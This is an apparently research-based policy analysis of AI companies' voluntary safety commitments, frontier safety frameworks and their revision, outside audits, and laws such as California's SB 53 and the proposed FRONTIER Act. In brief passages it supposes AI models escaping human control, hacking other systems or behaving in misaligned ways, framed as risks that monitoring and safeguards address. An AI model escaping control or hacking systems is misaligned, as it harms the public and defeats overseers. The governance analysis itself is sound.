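- reward outsiders who report flaws;
- help people recognise AI-made sound and images, for example with watermarks;
- publish reports on what their models can do, where they fail and what people should not use them for;
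- study risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy;
- build AI that helps with large problems such as climate change and cancer.

According to the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the companies intended to keep these promises until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. President Trump later rescinded Joe Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody formally ended the commitments.

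In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They included China's Zhipu, France's Mistral, South Korea's Samsung and most of the large American developers. Each company promised to publish a framework for handling severe risks. The company would decide in advance what level of risk was intolerable, explain how it would stay below that level, and not develop or deploy a model if it could not. This last promise went much further than anything in the White House text, because keeping it could require a company to stop its main business.

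Anthropic published a frontier safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within months. Such a framework usually names a dangerous capability, describes how the company will test for it, and sets out the safeguards required if a model has that capability. For example, one of Anthropic's thresholds is whether a model could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon. A model that reaches this threshold needs stronger protection against misuse and theft.

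*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) counted 13 organisations that had published a framework by October 2025. Only ten of them were among the 16 original Seoul signatories, so six signatories had apparently not published one, though this was the easiest of their promises to keep. One of the six, Zhipu (now Z.ai), still had no published framework in mid-2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

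### Scoring the White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough check on any of these promises. It divides the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on their wording. For red-teaming, for example, the indicators cover whether a company tested its models internally, used outside experts, and tested for all the risks listed in the commitment.

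Two of the researchers independently scored all 16 companies on all 30 indicators. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, about 76%, and the whole team discussed the rest. The scores were based only on what the companies had published by the end of 2024, not on leaks or press reports. A company scored 1 on an indicator if its documents showed that it had done what the indicator described, and 0 if the researchers did not find enough evidence.

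The average company scored 53%. OpenAI did best with 83%, or 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed less than six months before the cutoff. The averages for the eight commitments varied even more:

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Watermarks and similar methods | 92% |
| Public reporting | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
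| Sharing information | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 35% |
| Society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 17%, or 23% in the detailed results |

The two figures for model weights differ because the summary lists Palantir among 11 companies that scored zero, while the detailed table shows it with full marks. Model weights had the lowest score of the eight under either figure.

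A company could score zero on seven of the eight commitments without having broken them, because only the one on public reporting required companies to publish anything about their conduct. Some details may also be unsafe or forbidden to publish. A detailed description of how a company guards its model weights could help a thief, and the company may not be free to reveal what it has told a government. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that at least one company met each of the security indicators, so the others could probably disclose more without much danger.

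Secrecy seems to explain much of the pattern in the scores. Model weights are among an AI company's most valuable property, and it would want to protect them even without a promise. The commitment to secure them should therefore have scored well if the scores mainly measured conduct. By contrast, all 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which also advertises the models. The scores seem to reflect both what companies do and what they like to publicize.

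Some high scores are also misleading. Many companies earned full marks for watermarking because they made no models that produce sound or images, although the eight that did averaged 84%. All 16 received a point for joining a safety forum because they belonged to the same government consortium. Meta got credit for protecting children by working with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child abuse material. Much of the promises' wording was too vague for a firm verdict, and the researchers gave companies the benefit of the doubt.

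The study can't show how much the commitments changed what companies did. The seven companies that signed first scored 69% on average, and the eight that signed in September 2023 scored 45%. Wang and colleagues think the first group's existing practices probably fitted the commitments better. If so, the scores partly reflect what companies were already doing, as von Stein found with governments that promised not to restrict foreign payments. The study also didn't score any companies that hadn't signed, so it can't test for adverse selection.

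Wang and colleagues recommend more precise promises, tailored to what each company does, with regular public reports on how it has kept them. The White House had not asked for any of this. A simple report after six months would have shown whether companies had kept many of the promises on which they scored zero.

### How Anthropic changed its promise to pause

The promises to pause are easier to check because companies published the old and new wording. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the first version of Anthropic's policy, which "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures fall behind.

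Williams and colleagues show that this promise had a very narrow exception from the start. In 2023 Anthropic said it might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. In October 2024 it widened the exception, saying it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection and so posed a serious risk to the world.

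Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still had that exception in a footnote, but the main text remained strict. If a model in training became as capable as one that needed the stronger security standard, Anthropic would pause the training until it met that standard. As a last resort, it would delete a model's weights.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which had addressed rivals in a footnote, made them central in version 3.0 (2026). The company now separates what it plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide recommendations "unilaterally".

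| | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Keep the risk from Anthropic's own models at an acceptable level | Carry out Anthropic's own plans, and argue for stricter rules for everyone |
| If safeguards are not ready | Restrict the model, and pause training of equally capable ones | Describe the gap in a public report |
| When rivals matter | Anthropic may lower its safeguards if a rival lacks equivalent ones | Anthropic promises to delay only if it has a clear lead, or if its rivals are demonstrably safer |
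| Outside review | A yearly check on procedures | The same, plus a public review of some risk reports |

In version 3.0, Anthropic's promise to delay covers "highly capable" models, which for now means those that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, into one. If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It can stop delaying sooner if it no longer thinks it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can contain the risk, it will delay until it can contain the risk as well as they do. It makes no promise to delay in other situations.

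Version 3.0 also added duties that make it easier to see what Anthropic is doing, although the other changes reduce what the company has to do. Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months and a roadmap of safety goals, which it calls public goals rather than hard commitments. If a published report covers a highly capable model and omits important information, an outside reviewer must see a nearly complete copy and comment on it publicly.

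Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) was the fourth revision in less than five months.

### Competitor clauses at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

Williams and colleagues, mostly from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a London research organisation, found that at least six companies took competitors into account in their frameworks. They compared wording from October 2025 or earlier.

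OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, had no clause about adjusting its safeguards in response to other developers. Under the second, from April 2025, OpenAI could adjust them if another developer released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to confirm the facts rigorously, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and publicly admit that it was making the change. It would also keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

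In February 2025 Google DeepMind wrote that it might not follow its protocols unless other developers took similar measures. It removed that sentence in September. The newer text still says that some measures would protect society only if all relevant organisations took them, and that the company may lower security for a model no more capable than public models with weaker security.

Meta included the comparison with rivals in its definition of a "critical" model. A Meta model reaches that threshold only if some catastrophic scenario would not happen without that particular model. If a rival had already released a model that could do the same harm, Meta's model might never count as critical, and Meta would not have to announce an exception. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applies this test in practice.

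### Why the companies changed course

In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) said the old policy had partly worked, because the need to comply had pushed the company to build better filters to block help with chemical and biological weapons. It said it had put the stronger safeguards into effect in May 2025 at reasonable cost.

Anthropic had expected clearer evidence of danger. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but these tests did not show that the risk was high either. Laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available before they finished. Anthropic had also hoped that governments would act as the dangers grew, but it thought American politics had moved towards competitiveness and growth instead. Some of the protection it expected to need might also be impossible for one company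 to achieve. It cited the research organisation RAND, which considers security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In the policy, Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace of development and the world could become less safe.

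This argument is reasonable, but it also applied in 2023, when Anthropic already had competitors. Since then, the demanding part of the promise had come closer to taking effect. Anthropic says it restructured the policy before reaching the higher levels, and that a pause that let careless rivals overtake it was likely enough to prepare for. Downs and his colleagues would have expected this, since the company kept the commitments it could easily meet and rewrote the rest before it had to act on them.

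The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments. The company did follow its own procedure, since version 2.2 of the policy let the board approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic had set up. But people who had relied on the promise to pause lost that promise, and they had little reason to care whether the company amended it by the correct procedure.

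NIH relaxed its DNA rules because the research looked safer than people had feared. Anthropic's main reasons for relaxing its own rules were that governments and rival companies had not done enough, and it did not claim that the danger had turned out to be small.

### The panel's verdict in July 2026

The Future of Life Institute, which organised the Asilomar AI Principles and the 2023 letter calling for a pause, publishes a regular index of AI companies' safety practices. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June. Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C and Meta got a D+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

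The Future of Life Institute concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all "weakened or voided" pledges to pause on their own if they approached danger thresholds. The reviewers thought these changes had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. They also criticised thresholds that nobody could measure and the power of OpenAI's leaders to overrule its safety advisers. It was unclear whether any internal body at Google DeepMind could stop a release without senior executives' agreement.

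The panel was not neutral. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic risks and that several panellists share its concerns. Mistral complained that the index penalises companies that release their models' weights. The grades also rely heavily on published documents, as Wang and colleagues' scores did, and four of the nine companies did not answer the institute's survey. These are good reasons to treat the grades as approximate, but they matter less for the finding on pauses, because anyone can compare the old and new texts.

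Some of the companies have since called for a different kind of pause, in which leading companies in several countries, including China, would stop at the same time under terms that everyone could verify. According to the institute, Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026 endorsed the option to slow or pause development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. None offered to stop first, and the proposals did not define what would start or end a pause.

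### Is a conditional promise weaker?

There is a good argument for making a safety promise depend on what rivals do. The prospect of retaliation can give a rival a reason to be careful, as with the two companies crawling the same website. A company that promises to be careful whatever happens gives its rivals no such reason, because they benefit from its caution however careless they are. A promise to match rivals' level of caution at least rewards them for being careful. It is also easier to believe, because keeping it would never leave the company far behind.

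This works only if companies can see what their rivals are doing. Williams and colleagues say a company must work out three things before it can safely lower its safeguards: whether the rival's model is really as dangerous, whether the rival's protection is really weaker, and whether lowering its own would leave the total risk about the same. Companies struggle to assess their own models and know much less about a competitor's. Commercial pressure also gives them a reason to believe that the competitor's safeguards are weak.

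The total risk may also rise when a second company copies a careless one. If two poorly protected models each have an independent 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is almost 2%. A second unprotected model also adds to the risk of deliberate misuse unless criminals already know about the first, can easily switch to it and gain nothing from using both. Harms such as bad medical advice grow with the number of people who use a poorly protected model. Williams and colleagues doubt that an airline could persuade its regulator to accept lower standards by pointing out that another airline had more fatal crashes.

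The wording of the condition determines what a company must do when it doesn't know enough about its rivals. Under Anthropic's 2025 footnote and OpenAI's clause, an unsure company had to keep its safeguards, because they stayed in place unless a rival was known to lack them. Under version 3.0, Anthropic may go ahead if it is unsure, because it has to delay only if it has clear evidence of its own lead or strong evidence that all its closest competitors are safe.

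As a hypothetical example, suppose a company has four competitors with highly capable models, all well protected, and an independent 80% chance of getting strong evidence about each one's protections. It would have strong evidence about all four only 41% of the time (0.8⁴). A promise that applies only when the company has such evidence about every rival would therefore have no effect in most cases, even though every rival's models were well protected.

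Version 3.0 is therefore weaker, but Anthropic is more likely to keep it, mainly because it will seldom have to give up much to do so. OpenAI's clause, as written, protects the public better, but nobody knows whether OpenAI would follow it under pressure. A conditional promise could still become strong if companies had reliable information about each other's safeguards. Anthropic recognises this and recommends that independent third parties judge every leading developer's safety case. Several arrangements that followed in 2026 could supply some of that information.

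### Government testing and the Joint Commitment

The White House issued an executive order on 2 June 2026, and the government wrote a voluntary framework for testing advanced models before release but did not publish it. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (2026) reported some of its contents in August. A developer can reportedly give the government a model for up to 30 days before release. The framework covers closed-weight models that are state-of-the-art and pose a national security risk, but a person familiar with an official briefing said that neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national security risk" was clearly defined. Smaller companies feared that the government and a few dominant firms were settling the rules between them.

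On 9 September a group of advocates asked the president to publish the text of the White House AI framework (*ARI's Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework (2026)*). Besides increasing openness, publication would let legislators elsewhere copy the framework. The Fair Information Practices spread because legislators in many countries could read and copy them.

Later that month, on 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed the 2023 commitments, did not sign this one. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* links the agreement to a series of AI hacking incidents, including one at Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. A class action blames OpenAI for that incident.

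Under the commitment, companies will monitor their models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether a model behaves as its developers intend) and give the responsible staff enough authority to prevent models from hacking into systems. Outsiders will assess each company's controls, and an independent committee of its board will review the results. President Trump called the agreement "morally binding", and nobody announced a penalty for breaking it. When he listed the agencies that could deal with people who misuse AI, he left out the Federal Trade Commission, the agency most likely to pursue a company for a false promise.

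The September text had no dates. On 3 December the companies and a White House task force agreed on some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

| Deadline | What each company should do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch for safety problems in its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Appoint an outside auditor |
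| 31 December 2026 | Announce a timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for these controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

These are more precise than most of the 2023 promises, and outsiders should be able to tell whether a company has hired an auditor. However, the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies and the government have also not fully defined the "critical areas" for the new controls, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), which draws on Semafor's reporting. A company could therefore meet every deadline with quite weak controls, much as chemical firms could satisfy Responsible Care by organising themselves without cutting pollution.

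### Outside reviewers and auditors

Anthropic and OpenAI have let outsiders examine their work from within. In October 2026 Anthropic announced, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had given six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, access similar to that of its own employees. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described similar arrangements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These evaluators work within agreed limits and publish independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

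The public and rival companies could learn much more from an outside review like this than from a company's own report. But the policy requires a review only when a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information. When Anthropic announced the policy in February, it said its current models did not yet require outside review, although it was already running pilots.

METR has less power than a bank examiner, who is backed by a regulator that can fine the bank or restrict its business. METR can publish criticism, but it would lose its access if Anthropic ended the arrangement. Its outside review is still much better than the self-assessment of early Responsible Care, especially if several organisations do the same work and a company cannot choose the most lenient.

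The companies will likewise hire their own auditors under the Joint Commitment, and it is unclear how independent the auditors will be. Under version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, people who review its risk reports may have no financial interest in Anthropic, and their organisation's income and reputation should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. This is a sensible rule, but nothing reported so far suggests that all six signatories must follow one like it.

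### The Dumfries House Principles

The newest promises came from Britain. By early December 2026, companies including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI had agreed to ten principles for a "human-centred approach" to AI. King Charles had invited AI developers and others to a meeting at Dumfries House in Scotland, and negotiations over the text began about two months before it was published. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that the principles were drafted by the Ditchley Foundation, a non-profit that runs conferences on relations between Britain and the United States.

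These principles came about more as they did at the 2017 Asilomar meeting than at the 1975 one. A respected host brought influential people together, and they agreed on general aims. The signatories include the companies that build the most advanced models, whereas most signers in 2017 were individuals. But the Ditchley Foundation has no more power over the signatories than the Future of Life Institute had over the 2017 signers, and it has said little about who will check whether they comply.

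### Who can make the companies keep their promises?

The older cases suggest looking at whether each promise has somebody who can revise it, a penalty for breaking it, outside checks, and a benefit to the company from keeping it.

| Promise | Who can revise it | Penalty | Outside checks | Benefit to the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House, 2023 | No permanent body | None | Outside red-teaming, but no check on compliance | Goodwill |
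| Seoul, 2024 | No permanent body | None | Each company decides | Goodwill abroad |
| Company frameworks | The company itself | Mostly bad publicity, though some laws now require frameworks | Some outside testing, and planned reviews of some Anthropic reports | Better internal planning, and readiness for regulation |
| Government testing, 2026 | The US government | None for staying out | The government tests the model | Advance warning of problems, and perhaps official approval |
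| Joint Commitment, 2026 | The companies and a White House task force | None | Auditors whom the companies hire | May help to avoid a federal law |
| Dumfries House, 2026 | Unclear | None announced | None announced | Good publicity |

AI companies revise their safety frameworks often. Anthropic published nine versions of its policy in less than three years, which is slower than NIH's quarterly revisions but faster than most legislatures. Unlike NIH, which revised rules for other people, Anthropic revises its own. An organization that can update its rules can also remove any that have become inconvenient, unless it answers to somebody who wants them kept.

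None of the joint promises has a formal penalty, but the US government can act against a developer. The Future of Life Institute reports that in June 2026 the Commerce Department, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to suspend its model Fable 5, which had been released days earlier. The department used its authority over exports and was not enforcing any of Anthropic's promises. NIH's Guidelines were strong because the agency tied a power it already had to a published set of rules. The White House has not done that with export controls or with its own very large purchases of technology.

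A credible threat of legislation could partly replace a penalty, but the federal threat is weak. Duball reports that Trump opposes a federal AI law and that Congress is deadlocked. Lawsuits worry the companies more. Anthropic warned potential investors about "significant and unpredictable legal claims" over its chatbots, and courts may look at a company's published safety policy when deciding whether it was careless. Williams and colleagues argue that a company could find it hard to call a harm unforeseeable if it had recognised the danger, protected against it and then weakened the protection because of a rival.

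Some promises benefit the company that makes them much more than others. A developer that protects its weights from thieves or stops its models from hacking other firms avoids losses of its own. It will probably keep those promises reasonably well even without enforcement, just as members of Responsible Care had fewer accidents. A company that paused would lose a great deal, while everyone, including its competitors, would share the benefit of the added safety. The same was true of cutting pollution, on which Responsible Care achieved little until it had outside checks, and perhaps not much afterwards.

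## AI principles and company frameworks that have entered law

No regulator can fine a company simply for breaking the promises it made at the White House or in Seoul, but legislators have made some AI soft law binding in two ways. They have copied general text into statutes, mostly from the OECD and European advisers. They have also required the largest developers to write safety frameworks and follow them, which makes a company's own policy legally binding.

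### The OECD's definition of an AI system

The OECD adopted its AI Principles in May 2019, about eight months after its expert group first met. Five principles ask anyone who develops or runs AI to ensure that it benefits people and the planet, respects human rights and fairness, can be explained and works safely, and to take responsibility for it. Five recommendations to governments include funding research, training workers and cooperating with each other. A 2024 revision gave more weight to countering misinformation, protecting the environment and overriding systems that go wrong. Pasqua's *Bridging Soft and Hard Law in AI Governance* reports that more than 40 countries have endorsed the principles.

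Legislators have copied the definition of an AI system, which determines what a law covers, more closely than any of the principles.

| Text | Objectives | How the system works | Outputs named |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2019 | "human-defined" | Makes outputs | Predictions, recommendations, decisions |
| US National AI Initiative Act, 2020 | "human-defined" | Makes outputs | Same three |
| European Commission's draft AI Act, 2021 | "human-defined" | Generates outputs, using listed techniques | Same three, plus content |
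| EU Council's draft, 2022 | "a given set" | Infers how to achieve them | Same four |
| European Parliament's draft, June 2023 | "explicit or implicit" | Generates outputs | Predictions, recommendations, decisions |
| OECD, November 2023 | "explicit or implicit" | Infers from its input how to generate outputs | Predictions, content, recommendations, decisions |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | "explicit or implicit" | Same as OECD, 2023 | Same four, in the same order |
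| Council of Europe AI convention, 2024 | "explicit or implicit" | Same as OECD, 2023 | Same four, in the same order |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | "explicit or implicit" | Same as OECD, 2023 | None |

The final AI Act's definition of an AI system follows the OECD's 2023 wording almost exactly, apart from moving the phrase about autonomy to the front. The OECD's main changes that year added references to content, inference and implicit objectives, but each had already appeared in an EU draft. Many EU governments belong to the OECD and the Commission takes part in its work, so the EU and the OECD were probably borrowing from each other.

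Small differences in the wording of the EU AI Act's definition of an AI system affect which software the law covers. Under the final definition, a system must infer how to produce its outputs, so the Act does not cover a program that only follows rules people wrote for it, such as a spreadsheet that applies a fixed formula. The Commission's draft included statistical methods in its list of AI techniques and could have covered much more ordinary software.

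Governments had good reasons to use the same definition of AI. A company that sells in several countries would rather not work out separately in each one whether its product counts as AI, and a legislature gives up little by borrowing a sentence that others already use. A similar coordination problem keeps networks on the same protocol. The definition is also the most technical sentence in the OECD's text, so its adoption is another counterexample to the idea that general wording makes soft law easy to adopt.

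### Which principles became duties

Most of the five principles have some counterpart in the AI Act, but they differ in how much the Act requires.

| OECD principle | Duties in the EU AI Act |
|---|---|
| Benefit to people and the planet | Very few; developers of general-purpose models must document energy use |
| Human rights, fairness and privacy | Bans on a few uses, such as social scoring; checks for bias in data; human oversight |
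| Transparency and explainability | Telling people they are dealing with AI; instructions for users; explanations of some decisions |
| Robustness, security and safety | Risk management, accuracy and cybersecurity |
| Accountability | Logs, technical documents and quality management |

The EU AI Act's bans on certain AI practices have applied since February 2025. Most of the Act's other duties concern high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing most of them by up to 16 months.

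Some of these duties came from sources other than the OECD. Pasqua traces the Act's requirements on transparency, accountability and fundamental rights to ethics guidelines that an EU expert group wrote in 2019. In *Normative Inflation and the Crying Wolf Effect*, Floridi traces them further back, to the AI4People list of 2018. He led AI4People and sat on the expert group, so he is well informed but not neutral. AI4People drew partly on the 2017 Asilomar AI Principles, so those may have had some distant influence on European law, but three rounds of redrafting make it impossible to say how much.

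The first principle and most of the recommendations to governments have mainly led to citations. Pasqua notes that the OECD's online policy observatory lists more than 900 national AI policies and initiatives, from over 80 countries, that are in line with the principles. This count is a weak measure of influence because almost any national AI strategy will favour growth, safety and research, and because the OECD compiles the list itself.

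Countries that endorsed the same AI principles have legislated differently. Australia endorsed the OECD principles in 2019 and published eight of its own that year. By Pasqua's account, it still had no AI-specific law and had issued further voluntary guidance in October 2025. EU members that endorsed the OECD principles now have a binding regulation. Since the OECD principles were identical, the difference came from the legislatures.

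### California: a duty to follow your own framework

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually known as SB 53, requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a frontier safety framework. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. A developer counts as large if it had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year and has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

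The statute lists subjects that a framework must cover, including how the company decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what it does to reduce that risk, how it guards model weights, whether it uses outside testers, and who inside the company makes sure that it follows the framework. The company decides how much risk is too much and which safeguards are good enough.

If a company writes that outside experts will test every new model for help with biological weapons before release, and then releases a model without that test, the state attorney general can sue for a penalty of up to $1 million. The same release would not be a violation if the company had written only that it "may consult outside experts where appropriate".

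The law also lets a company weaken its framework. The company must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change, and the new version must still cover every subject on the list. For example, a company could lawfully drop a promise to pause if it explained why.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, point out that it is still unclear what counts as a violation. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had classed the model as highly capable at hacking, and the group argued that the company's framework required safeguards against misaligned behaviour in any such model. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were needed only if the model could also work on its own for long periods, and that the wording had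 been ambiguous. Under SB 53 a court could in principle reject OpenAI's interpretation of its own wording, which nobody could do when the framework was only a voluntary policy.

A company can also keep its more ambitious promises out of the legal document. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for the California law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. This is a reasonable way to protect a policy the company wants to revise often, but the document most outsiders read may not be the one the attorney general can enforce.

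### New York and the European Union

New York's legislature originally passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, which would have forbidden a large developer to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Before Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, she and the legislature agreed to replace most of it with text close to California's, which removed the ban. New York's law is still tougher in a few respects. Developers must report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, where California normally allows 15 days, and a repeat violation can cost up to $3 million.

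The EU's AI Act requires every developer of a very capable general-purpose model to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale harms to the public. The voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, describes one way to meet that duty. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. A company that does not sign must still show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

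A company that signs the Code must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets the Code's criteria. The company must state in advance what level of risk it would accept, and it may proceed with a model only if the risk is within that level. This is quite close to companies' promise in Seoul to stop, although each company again sets its own level. A company may revise its framework if it records what changed and why, but the new version must still meet the Code's criteria.

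In Europe, the Commission can fine a company that breaks its framework only if it finds that the company breached the AI Act. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of 10 billion euros could be fined up to 300 million. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, regardless of the company's size.

| Instrument | Penalty | May the company weaken its framework? | Status |
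|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Up to $1 million per violation | Yes, if it publishes the change and its reasons | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | Much as in California | Signed, and due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU Code of Practice | Fines under the AI Act, up to 3% of turnover | Yes, but not below the Code's criteria | In use, with the Commission able to impose fines since August 2026 |
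| FRONTIER Act | Up to $1 million per violation per day | Not below federal minimum requirements | A bill, still in committee in early September 2026 |

### The FRONTIER Act

The bill in the last row would create a national version of the same duty. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July 2026, according to Obernolte's office (*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

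The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes what the bill would add to California's approach. A new Commerce Department official would have 180 days to write minimum requirements for frameworks. An independent auditor would check each year whether each large developer had complied with its own framework, and the developer would have to publish a redacted report. The penalty would accrue daily, so a 90-day violation could cost up to $90 million.

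The largest developers, with revenues above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending, would also have to hire a verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier would judge whether the company's framework and safeguards were adequate, as well as whether the company had followed its framework. Under the bill, safeguards are adequate if they make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. People disagree greatly about both, so the verifier would have wide discretion. If it found an imminent danger, it would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model.

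In return, the bill would stop states from imposing their own duties on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. The summary names the laws in California, New York and Illinois as targets. The sponsors narrowed this provision before introducing the bill, leaving states free to regulate child safety, privacy and consumer protection. A press release from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan says the change met the main objection of Public Knowledge, a consumer group that now supports the bill.

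The bill had made little progress by September. In early September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) showed no action since the day the bill was introduced, when the House sent it to two committees. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no consensus in Congress that month and reported that President Trump still opposed regulation. Everett and Gold's *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (2026) reported the same week that Congress had essentially lost its chance to act before the 3 November elections. Any bill that has not passed both houses when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

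Both SB 53 and the federal bill identify frontier models by the amount of computing used to train them. A developer that built an equally dangerous model with less computing could fall outside the rules. The federal bill would let the new official raise the threshold by regulation, but the summary mentions no power to lower it.

### What twelve frameworks promised

If the law holds companies to their own frameworks, its effect depends on what those frameworks contain. Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI assessed the frameworks of the 12 companies that had published them after the Seoul summit. They scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria based on practices in aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries.

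Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers calculated that a company adopting the best practices found among the 12 would score 51%. The gap was widest for governance, meaning who makes decisions and who checks them, where such a company would score 75% and the median was 20%. Companies could close much of this gap without new science, for example by appointing a senior risk officer or involving internal auditors. Seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit.

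Even the combined best practices scored only 28% on analysing and evaluating risk. The researchers wanted each company to state the most risk it would accept, as a probability and a severity, and to link measurable warning signs to measurable safeguards. A company might say, to use invented numbers, that if a model doubles the number of beginners who complete a dangerous laboratory task, its filters must block 999 out of 1,000 attempts to get such help. An outsider could check a rule like that. The frameworks instead relied on words such as "severe" and "acceptable", and every company scored below 25% on defining its tolerance for risk.

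These scores have limitations. SaferAI itself had proposed the ideal framework in an earlier paper, and it is very demanding for a young industry. The scores reflect what companies promised rather than what they did, and the presence of a commitment more than its quality. The study also predates changes several companies made in 2026. Regardless of the exact scores, the weakness that matters most for the law is vague wording. Companies wrote that they "may consider" pausing, or would act "as appropriate", and it is very hard to prove that anyone has broken such a promise.

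### What the law gains by enforcing weak promises

Several Seoul signatories apparently decided not to have a framework. A company above California's thresholds must now publish one even if it never made a voluntary promise, and it cannot withdraw the framework when circumstances change.

The law also makes it easier to see when companies weaken their commitments. Stelling and colleagues complain that outsiders cannot tell a sensible update from a weaker commitment without a record of changes and the reasons for them. SB 53 and the EU Code both require companies to explain such changes. SB 53 also forbids materially false statements about compliance and protects employees who report serious dangers. An employee who knows that the company skipped a promised test can now cite a law when reporting it to a state office.

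California's fines themselves are probably too small to matter much. If keeping a promise delayed a product by a month and cost the company $50 million (an invented figure), a $1 million penalty would still be cheaper than complying, even if the state were certain to detect the violation. Bad publicity, or a private lawsuit that used the violation as evidence of carelessness, could cost far more than the fine.

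Enforcement risks weakening the promises further, because every precise commitment in a framework gives the attorney general something to sue over, and companies can avoid this by being vague. American privacy notices had the same problem, since companies wrote the notices that the Federal Trade Commission enforced. It is too early to know whether frameworks will also become vaguer. Comparing versions from before and after January 2026, criterion by criterion, would be a good way to find out, with SaferAI's scores as a baseline.

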